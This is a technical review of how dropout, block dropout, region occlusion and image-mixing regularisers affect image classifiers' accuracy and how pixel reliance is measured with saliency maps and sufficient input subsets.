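# Regularisation against reliance on specific pixels in image networks: effects on generalisation and on saliency explanations

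## What does it mean for an image network to rely on specific pixels?

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "goldfinch" or "traffic light". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through many simple arithmetic steps, using weights that are adjusted during training on labelled examples. Such a network can often reach a confident and correct answer from a small part of the image, such as a bird's head, a strip of sky or a few dozen scattered pixels. Many researchers consider this a weakness, because that part may be missing from the next photograph or may be only incidentally related to the class. They have proposed training methods that switch off parts of the network at random, hide regions of the training images, or add a penalty when attention or attribution concentrates in one place.

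Proponents of this regularisation usually claim that it improves accuracy on new images and produces better saliency maps, which are heat maps of how much each pixel or region contributed to the output. The two claims need separate evidence, and both depend on what "relying on specific pixels" means.

### From image to class score

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, known as filters, across the image. At each position the filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, and the sums form a new grid, the feature map. The next layer does the same to the feature maps of the layer before. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours, later ones to textures and parts of objects. The grids shrink along the way, so one cell of a late feature map summarises a sizeable region of the photograph. Many designs then average each of the last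 feature maps over all positions and take a weighted sum:

$$S^c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ is the weight linking that map to class $c$. A final softmax step converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the largest is the network's confidence. Four convolutional designs recur in the experiments: VGG, a plain stack of layers; ResNet, which adds connections that skip layers; Inception, which runs filters of several sizes side by side; and ConvNeXt, a ResNet updated with design choices from transformers.

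A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a token, a vector that also encodes the patch's position. Each layer then updates every token using a weighted sum of the information in all the tokens. The weight $a_{ij}$ of token $j$ in the sum for token $i$ depends on how well the two vectors match. The weights for token $i$ sum to one and form an attention row. After the last layer, the class scores are a linear function of one extra "class" token or of the average of all tokens. An attention row can link opposite corners of the image in the first layer, whereas a small filter mixes only neighbouring pixels.

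### Overfitting, and two kinds of new image

Training lowers a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training images while its accuracy on unseen images stalls or falls, because it has learned peculiarities of the training set. A regulariser is any change to training, such as penalising large weights, that is meant to improve performance on unseen data rather than on the training set.

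"Unseen" covers two situations. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images. Under distribution shift, test images differ from training images in some systematic way, such as noise, a new hospital or a new style. The usual test beds are these:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes (CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes).
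- ImageNet, in its standard form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to ImageNet's validation images; CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.
- ImageNet-A collects unaltered photographs that its compilers chose because a standard ResNet misclassified them.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

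The difference matters because networks can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier whose output depended on rulers, which dermatologists had placed beside lesions they already suspected were cancerous. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this reliance on rulers does not lower test accuracy as long as the test images come from the same clinics, so test accuracy does not reveal it.

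### Four ways to draw a saliency map

The oldest of the four is the input gradient, the partial derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large value means that the score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel. The method needs only one backward pass through the network, but it fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives $x$ no credit, even though increasing $x$ from 0 raised the output to 1.

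Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable case, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the full credit of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, but this doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the inputs. For $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, although setting $x_2$ to zero would also reduce the output to zero. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, gives each input half the credit, and Sundararajan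 and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get that map's importance, and then add up the feature maps with those weights, keeping only positive values:

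$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k\Big)$$

A Grad-CAM map has the same resolution as the network's feature maps, 14 × 14 cells for a VGG network, and software then enlarges it to the size of the photograph. Each cell corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels, so a paper that uses Grad-CAM to infer reliance on specific pixels has only measured reliance on regions.

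Occlusion is the most direct of the four. It covers one patch of the image, runs the network again, records how far the score falls, and repeats this at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produces very similar maps with orders of magnitude less computation. Covering one patch at a time can also miss pixels that the network uses. If either eye of a cat is enough for the label, covering one eye doesn't change the score, so the map marks both eyes as unimportant.

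That blind spot is one case of a more general difference between sensitivity, which is how strongly the output responds to small changes in a pixel, and sufficiency, which is whether a set of pixels is enough to preserve the output. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this difference. A pixel may have a large gradient even though the rest of the image encodes the same information, and a pixel with a small gradient may still be needed to preserve the output. Finding out how little of an image suffices therefore requires removing the rest and checking the output.

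### Measures of concentration

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence at or above a threshold $\tau$ when all other pixels are masked. Let $x_S$ be the image in which the pixels in $S$ keep their values and every other pixel takes its average value over the dataset, and let $f_c$ be the network's confidence in class $c$. Then $S$ is a sufficient input subset if $f_c(x_S)\ge\tau$ and no smaller set inside $S$ meets the same condition. The size of $S$ as a share of the image measures concentration.

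The share of an image that a network needs to keep its prediction depends heavily on how it is measured. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) sets no confidence threshold and requires only that the top class stay the same. Across 15 ImageNet models, the average share needed ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt to 25% for an Inception model. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid and looks for sets of whole patches that keep 90% of the original confidence. For 80% of ImageNet's validation images, a VGG network needed at most ten patches, or about a fifth of the image. Because the methods differ, these shares can hardly be compared across studies, though they can be compared between models in the same study.

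Measuring the share of a saliency map above a threshold takes much less computation. Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, scale each map so that its maximum is 1 and calculate the proportion of pixels above 0.5. Their interest began when they trained a VGG11 network on Imagenette, a ten-class extract of ImageNet, and watched its Grad-CAM maps. In the first epochs (passes through the training data), the maps covered whole foreground objects. By the last, they had shrunk to small details, and the gap between training and test performance had widened. The researchers took this as a hint of overfitting. It is only a hint, because accuracy, confidence and many other things also change during training, so the correlation does not show that one change caused the other.

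The measure also depends on the highest score, so it can change even when most regions contribute exactly as much as before. If four regions score 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, all of them lie above half the maximum and the share is 100%. If the first score doubles and the others stay the same, only the first region lies above half the maximum and the share drops to 25%.

For transformers, the natural measure is the spread of attention. The entropy of an attention row, $-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$, is zero when a token attends to only one token and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when it attends equally to all $n$. The overlap between rows is a separate quantity. If each of 196 tokens attends to a single, different token, every row has zero entropy, yet the layer as a whole draws on the entire image. If all 196 tokens attend to the same ten instead, each row is broader, but the layer leaves out most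 of the image. Neither quantity translates directly into pixels, because in later layers every token already mixes information from many patches.

### The overinterpretation experiments

The best-known evidence that networks can classify images from very few pixels comes from a study by Carter and colleagues. They use the word "overinterpretation" for strong class evidence in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and used backward selection to search for sufficient input subsets.

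1. Take the whole image and note the network's confidence in the class it predicts.
2. For every pixel still in place, mask that pixel alone and run the network.
3. Remove for good the pixel whose masking costs the least confidence, and record its place in the order.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pixels remain.
5. Starting from the blank image, put pixels back in reverse order of removal until the confidence reaches the threshold, here 99%.

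A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels, so steps 1 to 4 take more than half a million runs of the network per image. For images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the average subset was between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 pixels. The subsets were this small partly because the networks were overconfident. After the researchers recalibrated ResNet18 so that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, its average subset grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image.

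They then kept the 5% of pixels that had survived longest in every image, blanked the rest, and measured percentage accuracy on the test set.

| Network | Whole images | Selected 5%, same network | Selected 5%, new network trained on them | Random 5%, new network trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

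The networks were as accurate on 5% of the pixels as on whole images, and on average slightly more confident. When the 5% was chosen at random instead, the same networks were 10% accurate, which is chance level.

This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because backward selection keeps the pixels that best support the class the network has already predicted, so a successful search almost guarantees that the first two columns match. The finding is that such subsets exist and are so small. This does not show that the network depends on those pixels when given the whole image. A separate objection is that an image with 95% of its pixels blanked is unlike anything in the training set.

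The subsets were also specific to one network, so training does not lead every network to use whatever information they carry. Subsets from one ResNet18 scored 94.8% on that network but 25.8% on a second ResNet18 with a different random starting point, 29.2% on a ResNet20 and 27.5% on a VGG16.

People struggled to classify the masked images. Four participants sorted 100 images into the ten classes, first with 5% of the pixels visible, then 30%, then 50%, and averaged 19%, 40% and 68% correct. Human accuracy on whole CIFAR-10 images is about 94%. The test was small, and the participants had not practised on masked images, but neither had the networks.

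Results from retraining are harder to interpret. New networks trained only on the selected 5% of pixels did about as well on the matching subsets of test images as the original networks did on whole images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets are valid statistical patterns of the benchmark. The positions of the selected pixels could also explain this accuracy. The original network guided the selection, on test images too, in favour of the class it predicted, so the positions can reveal its prediction whatever the pixels' colours. Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured this kind of leak on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), using masks from gradient-based saliency methods. A ResNet-18 given only the shape of the mask, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% with full images. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*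 (2021), Jethani and colleagues found that selection methods encoded certain handwritten digits by picking a few pixels or none. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes a case where one pixel from an irrelevant area gave a retrained predictor 72% accuracy.

Results in the appendix of the overinterpretation study are consistent with a leak from the network that selects the pixels to the network trained on them. ResNet20 reached 92.5% accuracy when trained on whole images, but 94.9% when trained on 5% subsets selected by ResNet18. ResNet18 fell from 95.2% on whole images to 92.5% on subsets selected by ResNet20. In both cases, accuracy was close to that of the network that selected the pixels. Removing 95% of an image cannot add information to it, so ResNet20's extra two points most likely came from ResNet18's predictions, encoded in the choice of pixels.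 Random subsets give a cleaner measure of how much the pixels themselves contribute, because a random choice encodes no predictions. With a random 5% of each CIFAR image, accuracy is about 50%, five times chance.

On ImageNet an exhaustive search would take about four billion runs per image, so the researchers ordered pixels by gradient and removed 100 at a time. For an Inception network, the average sufficient subset at 90% confidence covered 9% of the image, ranging from 1.1% for the class "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". Many subsets lay outside the object, such as on the plate and table for a pizza, on bamboo for a panda, and on the sky for a traffic light. Retraining was less informative on ImageNet. New Inception networks reached 71.4% accuracy on the selected 10% of pixels and 64.5% on a random 10%, but the random pixels gave slightly higher top-five accuracy.

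The heavy concentration of these subsets along image borders also calls for some caution, because a subset's location depends partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the same gradient-based search found subsets concentrated at the edges, while the exhaustive search found them elsewhere for the same networks. When the researchers broke ties at random, a cluster of pixels along the bottom edge for ResNet20 moved towards the centre. They point out that every subset is nevertheless sufficient.

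### Few pixels, wrong pixels and narrow maps

A small sufficient subset, dependence on a shortcut, and a narrow saliency map are three different properties, though discussions of these results tend to conflate them. In an invented example, a photograph of a cow in a pasture is divided into eight regions, four of cow and four of grass, and $x_i$ is the strength of the feature that a network detects in region $i$, with $x_i = 0$ for a masked region. Three networks compute the score for "cow" in different ways. The threshold for sufficiency is 0.99, and the saliency map comes from integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline.

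| Score for "cow" | Feature strengths | Sufficient subset | Map above half its maximum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1-\prod(1-0.99x_i)$ over cow regions | all 1 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | cow |
| B: average of $x_i$ over grass regions | all 1 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | grass |
| C: minimum of $x_i$ over cow regions | head 1, others 3 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | cow |

Network A needs only one region, but its evidence is sound and its map covers the whole animal. Network B has learned to use grass as a shortcut and will miss a cow on a beach, even though it needs all the grass in the picture and its map is as broad as A's. Network C's map is narrow and falls entirely on the head, because the head is the part that limits the score. Masking any other part of the cow also reduces the score to zero, so a regulariser that broadened C's map would be correcting an artefact of the saliency method.

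Network A also shows why a sufficient subset need not be necessary. Any one of the four cow regions is enough, so the network can lose any three. The 2018 paper by Carter and colleagues gives a procedure for the general case. When the score is the maximum of several detectors, each using its own set of pixels, the procedure returns each set separately, as alternatives. When the score is the minimum, it returns the union of the sets, and the network needs all of it.

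Real networks show both patterns. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images where a small patch was enough for the label, but removing that patch did not lower the confidence. In *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024), a ResNet-101 had between three and six separate sufficient regions in each of the images shown, and for cats these included the left and right eyes and ears. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) counted sufficient sets of patches, allowing overlaps, on 5,000 ImageNet images and found roughly 7 to 13 per image, each containing about 6 to 9 of the 49 patches. Convolutional networks with modern training tended to have many small sufficient sets. Transformers trained without a convolutional teacher needed somewhat larger sets, but their confidence declined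 more gradually as patches were removed.

A small subset can therefore indicate redundancy, which is a strength, as easily as fragility. Studies also disagree on how subset size relates to accuracy. Carter and colleagues found larger subsets for correctly classified CIFAR-10 images than for misclassified ones, at every confidence threshold. Kelly and colleagues, who used a looser definition and ImageNet, found that misclassified images needed larger subsets, by about 2.6 percentage points of the image. Among their 15 models, the ConvNeXt and EVA networks (EVA is a very large vision transformer) needed only 5% to 8% of the image and reached 88% to 89% accuracy, while the Inception networks needed 23% to 25% and reached 80% to 84%. The models differ in size and training data, so this does not show that small subsets help, but it is evidence against using subset size as a measure of quality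 when comparing networks.

Masking the first subset and searching again would show whether a given image contains another sufficient one. The overinterpretation study extracted only one subset per CIFAR-10 image, so it doesn't show how many others there were. Shitole and colleagues searched for more than one sufficient set of patches per image and found that redundancy was less common than the examples suggest. When they allowed no overlap between sets, they found only one sufficient set in 79% to 87% of images, and two in most of the rest. When they allowed sets to share one patch, the average rose to between three and five per image. Their searches were not exhaustive, so these are minimum counts.

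## How do random dropping and occlusion work, and do they raise accuracy?

Random dropping and occlusion remove something different on every training pass, which may be a single unit, a whole feature map, a square of a feature map, or a region of the input image. Because no particular activation or pixel is always available, training encourages the network to use others as well. The selection is random and does not depend on what the network uses, and nothing is removed at test time.

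### Dropping single units

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. A unit is one activation in a layer. Each time the network processes a training image, every unit in the chosen layer falls to zero with probability $p$, usually 0.5:

$$\tilde a_i=m_i\,a_i,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}0&\text{with probability }p\\1&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}$$

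Over many passes, the average of $\tilde a_i$ is $(1-p)\,a_i$. At test time every unit is active, so with $p=0.5$ the next layer would receive about twice the input it received in training. Hinton and colleagues correct for this by halving the outgoing weights. Most software now makes the equivalent correction during training, by dividing the surviving activations by $1-p$, so the test network needs no change.

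Randomly dropping units from a layer of $N$ units can produce $2^N$ different networks, which share weights. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, halving the weights gives exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all $2^N$ networks. In deeper networks, it gives an approximation.

In early experiments with dropout, Hinton and colleagues raised accuracy from 83.4% to 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.4% to 57.6% on a 1,000-class ImageNet subset from a 2010 competition. In both cases they applied dropout to a single layer that came after all the convolutional ones. They chose each network's architecture by testing many candidates with dropout on. A different architecture might have done better without dropout, so part of the six-point gain on ImageNet may come from that choice.

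### Why single-unit dropout is weak in convolutional layers

*Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks* (Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues, 2014) describes a network that finds elbows, wrists and other joints in photographs of people. Applying standard dropout to the network's feature maps slowed training but did not prevent overfitting.

They traced the problem to the similarity of neighbouring activations. Natural images mostly change gradually from one pixel to the next, so two adjacent cells of a feature map, $f_a$ and $f_b$, usually hold nearly the same value. The next layer's filter slides over both cells, and each contributes to the gradient that updates the filter's weights. If dropout removes $f_b$, the almost identical contribution from $f_a$ remains. The update keeps its direction and only becomes smaller, much as it would with a lower learning rate.

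DeVries and Taylor (2017) give a second reason in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*. A convolutional layer uses the same small filters at every position, so it has far fewer weights than a fully connected layer and needs less regularisation.

*Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) reports 94.8% accuracy for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without removing any pixels. Dropping individual pixels at random lowered accuracy to 94.6% when each pixel had a 0.1% chance of removal, and to 93.6% when the chance was 10%. Erasing a single rectangle raised it to 95.7%. Pixel dropout had helped Hinton and colleagues classify handwritten digits with a network that had no convolutional layers. They were already dropping half the hidden units, and dropping 20% of the pixels as well cut errors from about 130 to 110 in 10,000.

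### Dropping channels and blocks

As a remedy, Tompson and colleagues proposed channel dropout, which they call SpatialDropout. It randomly drops whole feature maps instead of individual activations, so the network cannot recover a dropped activation from its neighbours in the same map. They report better detection of body joints, especially on a data set with only about 4,000 training images, but they did not test image classification.

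*DropBlock* (Ghiasi, Lin and Le, 2018) removes contiguous squares from a feature map, which is intermediate between dropping single units and dropping whole maps. Its inputs are the share $k$ of activations to keep and the side length $b$ of each square. For a feature map of side length $s$, the algorithm has three steps.

1. At each position where a complete square would fit, start a block with probability $\gamma$, the seed rate.
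2. Set every activation inside the blocks to zero.
3. Scale up the surviving activations by the ratio of all cells to surviving cells.

The seed rate follows from the share to remove:

$$\gamma=\frac{1-k}{b^2}\cdot\frac{s^2}{(s-b+1)^2}$$

The first factor is small because each seed removes $b^2$ activations instead of one. The second factor compensates for the positions near the edge, where no seed can fall.

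To remove 10% of a 7 × 7 feature map, unit dropout makes 49 independent draws. DropBlock with 3 × 3 squares has only 25 possible centres, so the seed rate is $(0.1/9)\times(49/25)\approx0.022$. It therefore drops 0.54 blocks per map on average, or 4.9 activations.

| | Unit dropout | DropBlock, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per map | 49 | 25 |
| Probability per draw | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Average number removed | 4.9 of 49 | 4.9 of 49, slightly fewer if blocks overlap |
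| Maps left whole | 0.6% | 58% |
| Chance that the central 3 × 3 area vanishes | 1 in a billion | more than 1 in 50 |

If a bird's head occupies those nine central cells, unit dropout will practically never hide it, while DropBlock will do so regularly.

Ghiasi and colleagues got their best ImageNet results by dropping 7 × 7 squares in the last two stages of a ResNet-50, where the feature maps measure 14 × 14 and 7 × 7. In the last stage, the square covers the whole map and the formula gives a seed rate of 0.1, so their method was channel dropout there. It removed parts of maps only in the second-to-last stage. They found that a constant drop rate hurt early learning, so they started at zero and increased the rate steadily during training.

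Dropping squares is a simplification, because the shape of the correlated regions varies from one channel to the next, according to *DropCluster* (2020). That paper proposes dropping groups of correlated activations instead.

### Hiding regions of the image

Dropping part of one feature map can leave the same information in another. DeVries and Taylor point out that if pixels are missing from the image, later layers can only infer them from their surroundings. Their method, Cutout, blanks one square per image, and Random Erasing, from Zhong and colleagues, overwrites one rectangle. *Hide-and-Seek* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2018) divides the image into a grid and hides many cells at once.

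| Method | Hidden region | Images affected | Filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | one square of fixed size, which may overhang the edge | all | zero, on data normalised to average zero |
| Random Erasing | one rectangle inside the image, 2% to 40% of its area | half | random pixel values |
| Hide-and-Seek, for classification | each grid cell with probability 0.5 | about half | average colour of the training set |

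The colour used to fill hidden regions matters because test images have no filled regions. Singh and colleagues use the average colour because it keeps the average input to the second layer about the same, although the variation around that average changes. A first-layer filter with weights $w_i$ normally outputs $\sum_i w_i x_i$, whose expected value over the training set is $\sum_i w_i\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average pixel. Over a hidden region filled with $\mu$, the output is exactly $\sum_i w_i\mu$. In practice, random values work equally well. On CIFAR-10, Zhong and colleagues measured 95.7% accuracy with either random values or the average colour, 95.4% with black and 95.2% with white, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training.

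All three methods also let the network see whole or nearly whole images. In Cutout, the square can extend past the edge of the image, which DeVries and Taylor describe as critical to good performance. On a 32 × 32 image, a 16 × 16 square kept fully inside would always hide 25% of the pixels. With a random centre, it hides 19% on average and as little as 6% in a corner. Keeping the square inside the image but applying it only half the time worked about as well.

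The best size for the occluding square depends on the task. DeVries and Taylor found that accuracy rose as the square grew, then fell until it was below that of ordinary training. Accuracy peaked at 16 × 16 pixels for CIFAR-10 but at 8 × 8 for CIFAR-100, which has more narrowly defined classes, such as five kinds of tree. They suggest that small details matter more for such classes and context matters less.

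### Replacing a region: CutMix

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, object that blank regions waste training pixels. Their method fills the gap with the same region of another training image and mixes the two labels by area:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda\,y_A+(1-\lambda)\,y_B$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside a rectangle and 1 elsewhere, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$ is the share of the first image that remains. For each new image, the method draws $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and makes the rectangle $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times as wide and as high as the image. With $\lambda=0.75$, the rectangle is half as wide and half as high as the image. If the first image shows a goldfinch and the second a traffic light, the label becomes 75% goldfinch and 25% traffic light. The label depends only on area, so it stays the same even if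 the pasted quarter contains only sky.

Mixup, an older related method, blends two whole images as $\lambda x_A+(1-\lambda)x_B$ and mixes their labels in the same proportion. It makes both images fainter but hides no region of either, so it is a useful comparison for methods that do. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) sorts more than 70 methods by whether they blend whole images, exchange regions or do both.

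### The reported gains

On CIFAR, hiding regions raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1 percentage points in strong networks already trained with random flips and crops. CutMix raised it by up to 2 points. In the table, Wide ResNet is a ResNet with more filters per layer, and PyramidNet is a ResNet whose layers widen gradually.

| Method | Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy, % | CIFAR-100 accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
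| Cutout | Wide ResNet | 96.1 → 96.9 | 81.2 → 81.6 |
| Random Erasing | Wide ResNet | 96.2 → 96.9 | 81.5 → 82.3 |
| Hide-and-Seek | ResNet-110 | 94.9 → 95.5 | 77.4 → 78.1 |
| CutMix | PyramidNet-200 | 96.2 → 97.1 | 83.6 → 85.5 |

Several teams trained the same network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Lee, Lee and Kim (2023) repeated the CutMix and Mixup comparisons five times each in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*. The table also includes label smoothing, which hides no part of the image and only lowers the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1.

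| Method | Study | Ordinary training, % | With the method, % | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit dropout | Ghiasi and colleagues | 76.5 | 76.8 | 0.3 |
| Channel dropout | Same | 76.5 | 77.4 | 0.9 |
| DropBlock | Same | 76.5 | 78.1 | 1.6 |
| Cutout | Same | 76.5 | 76.5 | 0.0 |
| Label smoothing | Same | 76.5 | 77.2 | 0.7 |
| Hide-and-Seek | Singh and colleagues | 76.2 | 77.2 | 1.1 |
| Cutout | Yun and colleagues | 76.3 | 77.1 | 0.8 |
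| Mixup | Same | 76.3 | 77.4 | 1.1 |
| CutMix | Same | 76.3 | 78.6 | 2.3 |
| Mixup | Lee and colleagues | 76.9 | 77.8 | 0.9 |
| CutMix | Same | 76.9 | 78.5 | 1.6 |

CutMix did best in both studies that tested it, though its advantage over ordinary training was smaller in the replication. The evidence for Cutout is mixed. Yun and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on ImageNet but not for their PyramidNet on CIFAR-100, while Ghiasi and colleagues found no gain on ImageNet. The ImageNet experiments differed in training length and possibly in the size of the masked square, and neither study isolates the cause of the different results.

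The shape of the removed region explains only part of DropBlock's 1.3-point lead over unit dropout. Ghiasi and colleagues applied unit dropout and channel dropout only to the convolutional branches of the ResNet. For their best DropBlock result, they also covered the skip connections and phased the removal in gradually, and both changes raised accuracy. Shape does explain some of the lead, because larger blocks generally beat blocks of one unit when they varied only the block size.

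Ghiasi and colleagues report the best validation accuracy reached during training rather than the final accuracy, as do Yun and colleagues. This raises every figure a little. It probably favours ordinary training slightly in the comparison, because networks without extra regularisation tended to get worse late in these long runs, and reporting the best epoch leaves out that decline.

### Larger data sets and newer recipes

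A regulariser should raise accuracy less when the rest of the training already limits overfitting, and some of the results fit this expectation. In DeVries and Taylor's experiments, Cutout raised the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a Wide ResNet by 2.1 points without other augmentation, but by 0.4 points with flips and crops. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, Cutout still added 1.5 points on top of flips and crops. DropBlock added 1.6 points to ResNet-50 but only 0.3 to AmoebaNet, a stronger network that already reached 82.3% on ImageNet and used dropout before its final layer.

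Other results don't fit this pattern. The gain from Random Erasing on CIFAR-10 changed little when the researchers also used flips and crops, from 1.2 points without either to 0.9 with both. On ImageNet, CutMix added 1.7 points to both ResNet-101 and the stronger ResNeXt-101, not much less than it added to ResNet-50. In *FMix*, which replaces the CutMix rectangle with irregular shapes, Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020) trained on progressively fewer CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that blending whole images helps most when data are scarce, and exchanging regions when data are abundant, which here means 50,000 small images.

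Ghiasi and colleagues noted in 2018 that recent convolutional networks rarely used unit dropout in their convolutional layers. This may be partly because dropout is less convenient than data augmentation. In *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*, Hernández-García and König (2019) trained several architectures on different amounts of data. Networks that relied on augmentation alone adapted easily when the architecture or amount of data changed, while dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) needed retuning. Image mixing carried over to transformers. Lee and colleagues mention that a widely used 2021 recipe for training vision transformers on limited data includes both Mixup and CutMix.

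The CIFAR and ImageNet gains come from convolutional networks trained on at most 1.3 million images, and most date from 2017 to 2019. It is therefore unclear what the best recipes of 2025 and 2026 should keep, or whether a network trained on hundreds of millions of images would still benefit. These comparisons also do not test masking in a supervised vision transformer, which could save computation by leaving out the tokens of hidden patches instead of filling the gaps with grey or noise.

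### Classes that lose accuracy

Mixing images can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. Lee and colleagues compared recall, the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly, with and without mixing for each ImageNet class. CutMix raised overall accuracy from 76.9% to 78.5%, but recall fell in 225 of the 1,000 classes, by 2 points on average. The other 775 must have gained about 2.7 points on average. With Mixup, recall fell in 332 classes. On CIFAR-100, Mixup raised recall for beetles by 7.3 points and lowered it for dolphins by 6.7.

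Some of these losses are due to chance. Lee and colleagues count a class as degraded if its recall falls at all, and ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so one image changes recall by 2 points in a single run. Averaging over five runs reduces the noise but does not remove it. Recall for some classes varied widely between runs, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect of mixing is hard to separate from other causes. Two groups of ordinarily trained networks would also differ in many classes, and counting those differences would show how many of the 225 to attribute to CutMix.

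Some evidence also points to a systematic effect. Lee and colleagues gave increasingly strong Mixup blends to a network trained without mixing. In most cases, its confidence in the correct class fell faster for the classes that Mixup had harmed. If mixing makes one class unrecognisable sooner than another, but the label still credits each class for its full share of the blend, the training labels are wrong more often for the first class. No simple property, such as how well the network recognised a class beforehand, predicted which classes Mixup would harm.

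Their remedy, DropMix, leaves a random share of the training images unmixed. With 10% unmixed on ImageNet, the number of classes harmed by CutMix fell from 225 to 187, and overall accuracy rose slightly, to 78.7%. For a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, leaving half the images unmixed cut the number of harmed classes from 21 to 12 and raised accuracy from 75.4% to 76.7%. Including whole images in training had also mattered for Cutout and Hide-and-Seek.

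Like mixing, ordinary cropping and colour changes favour some classes over others, according to earlier findings that Lee and colleagues cite. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies across classes, and reports that a modified training procedure limits this effect.

### Does higher accuracy show broader evidence?

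Accuracy gains alone cannot show that a network now uses more of the image, although the researchers who proposed these methods often present them as a sign of it. Methods that hide nothing produce similar gains. On ImageNet, label smoothing raised ResNet-50's accuracy more than unit dropout did, and in experiments by Yun and colleagues, Mixup raised accuracy more than Cutout. Hiding regions also multiplies the number of distinct training images, which makes them harder to memorise. Harris and colleagues give this as the reason CutMix works, and it could raise accuracy without the network using more of each image.

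They also measured Grad-CAM heat, and the result counts against inferring from higher accuracy that a network uses more of the image. For five networks per method, they summed the heat over each CIFAR-10 test image and averaged the totals. The average was 146 for ordinary training, 162 for Mixup and 131 for CutMix. CutMix, which hides regions, had the smallest total even though it raises accuracy on CIFAR-10. The sum depends on both the strength and the extent of the heat, so a lower total need not mean a narrower map, but the result does not support the idea that CutMix spreads the evidence over more of the image.

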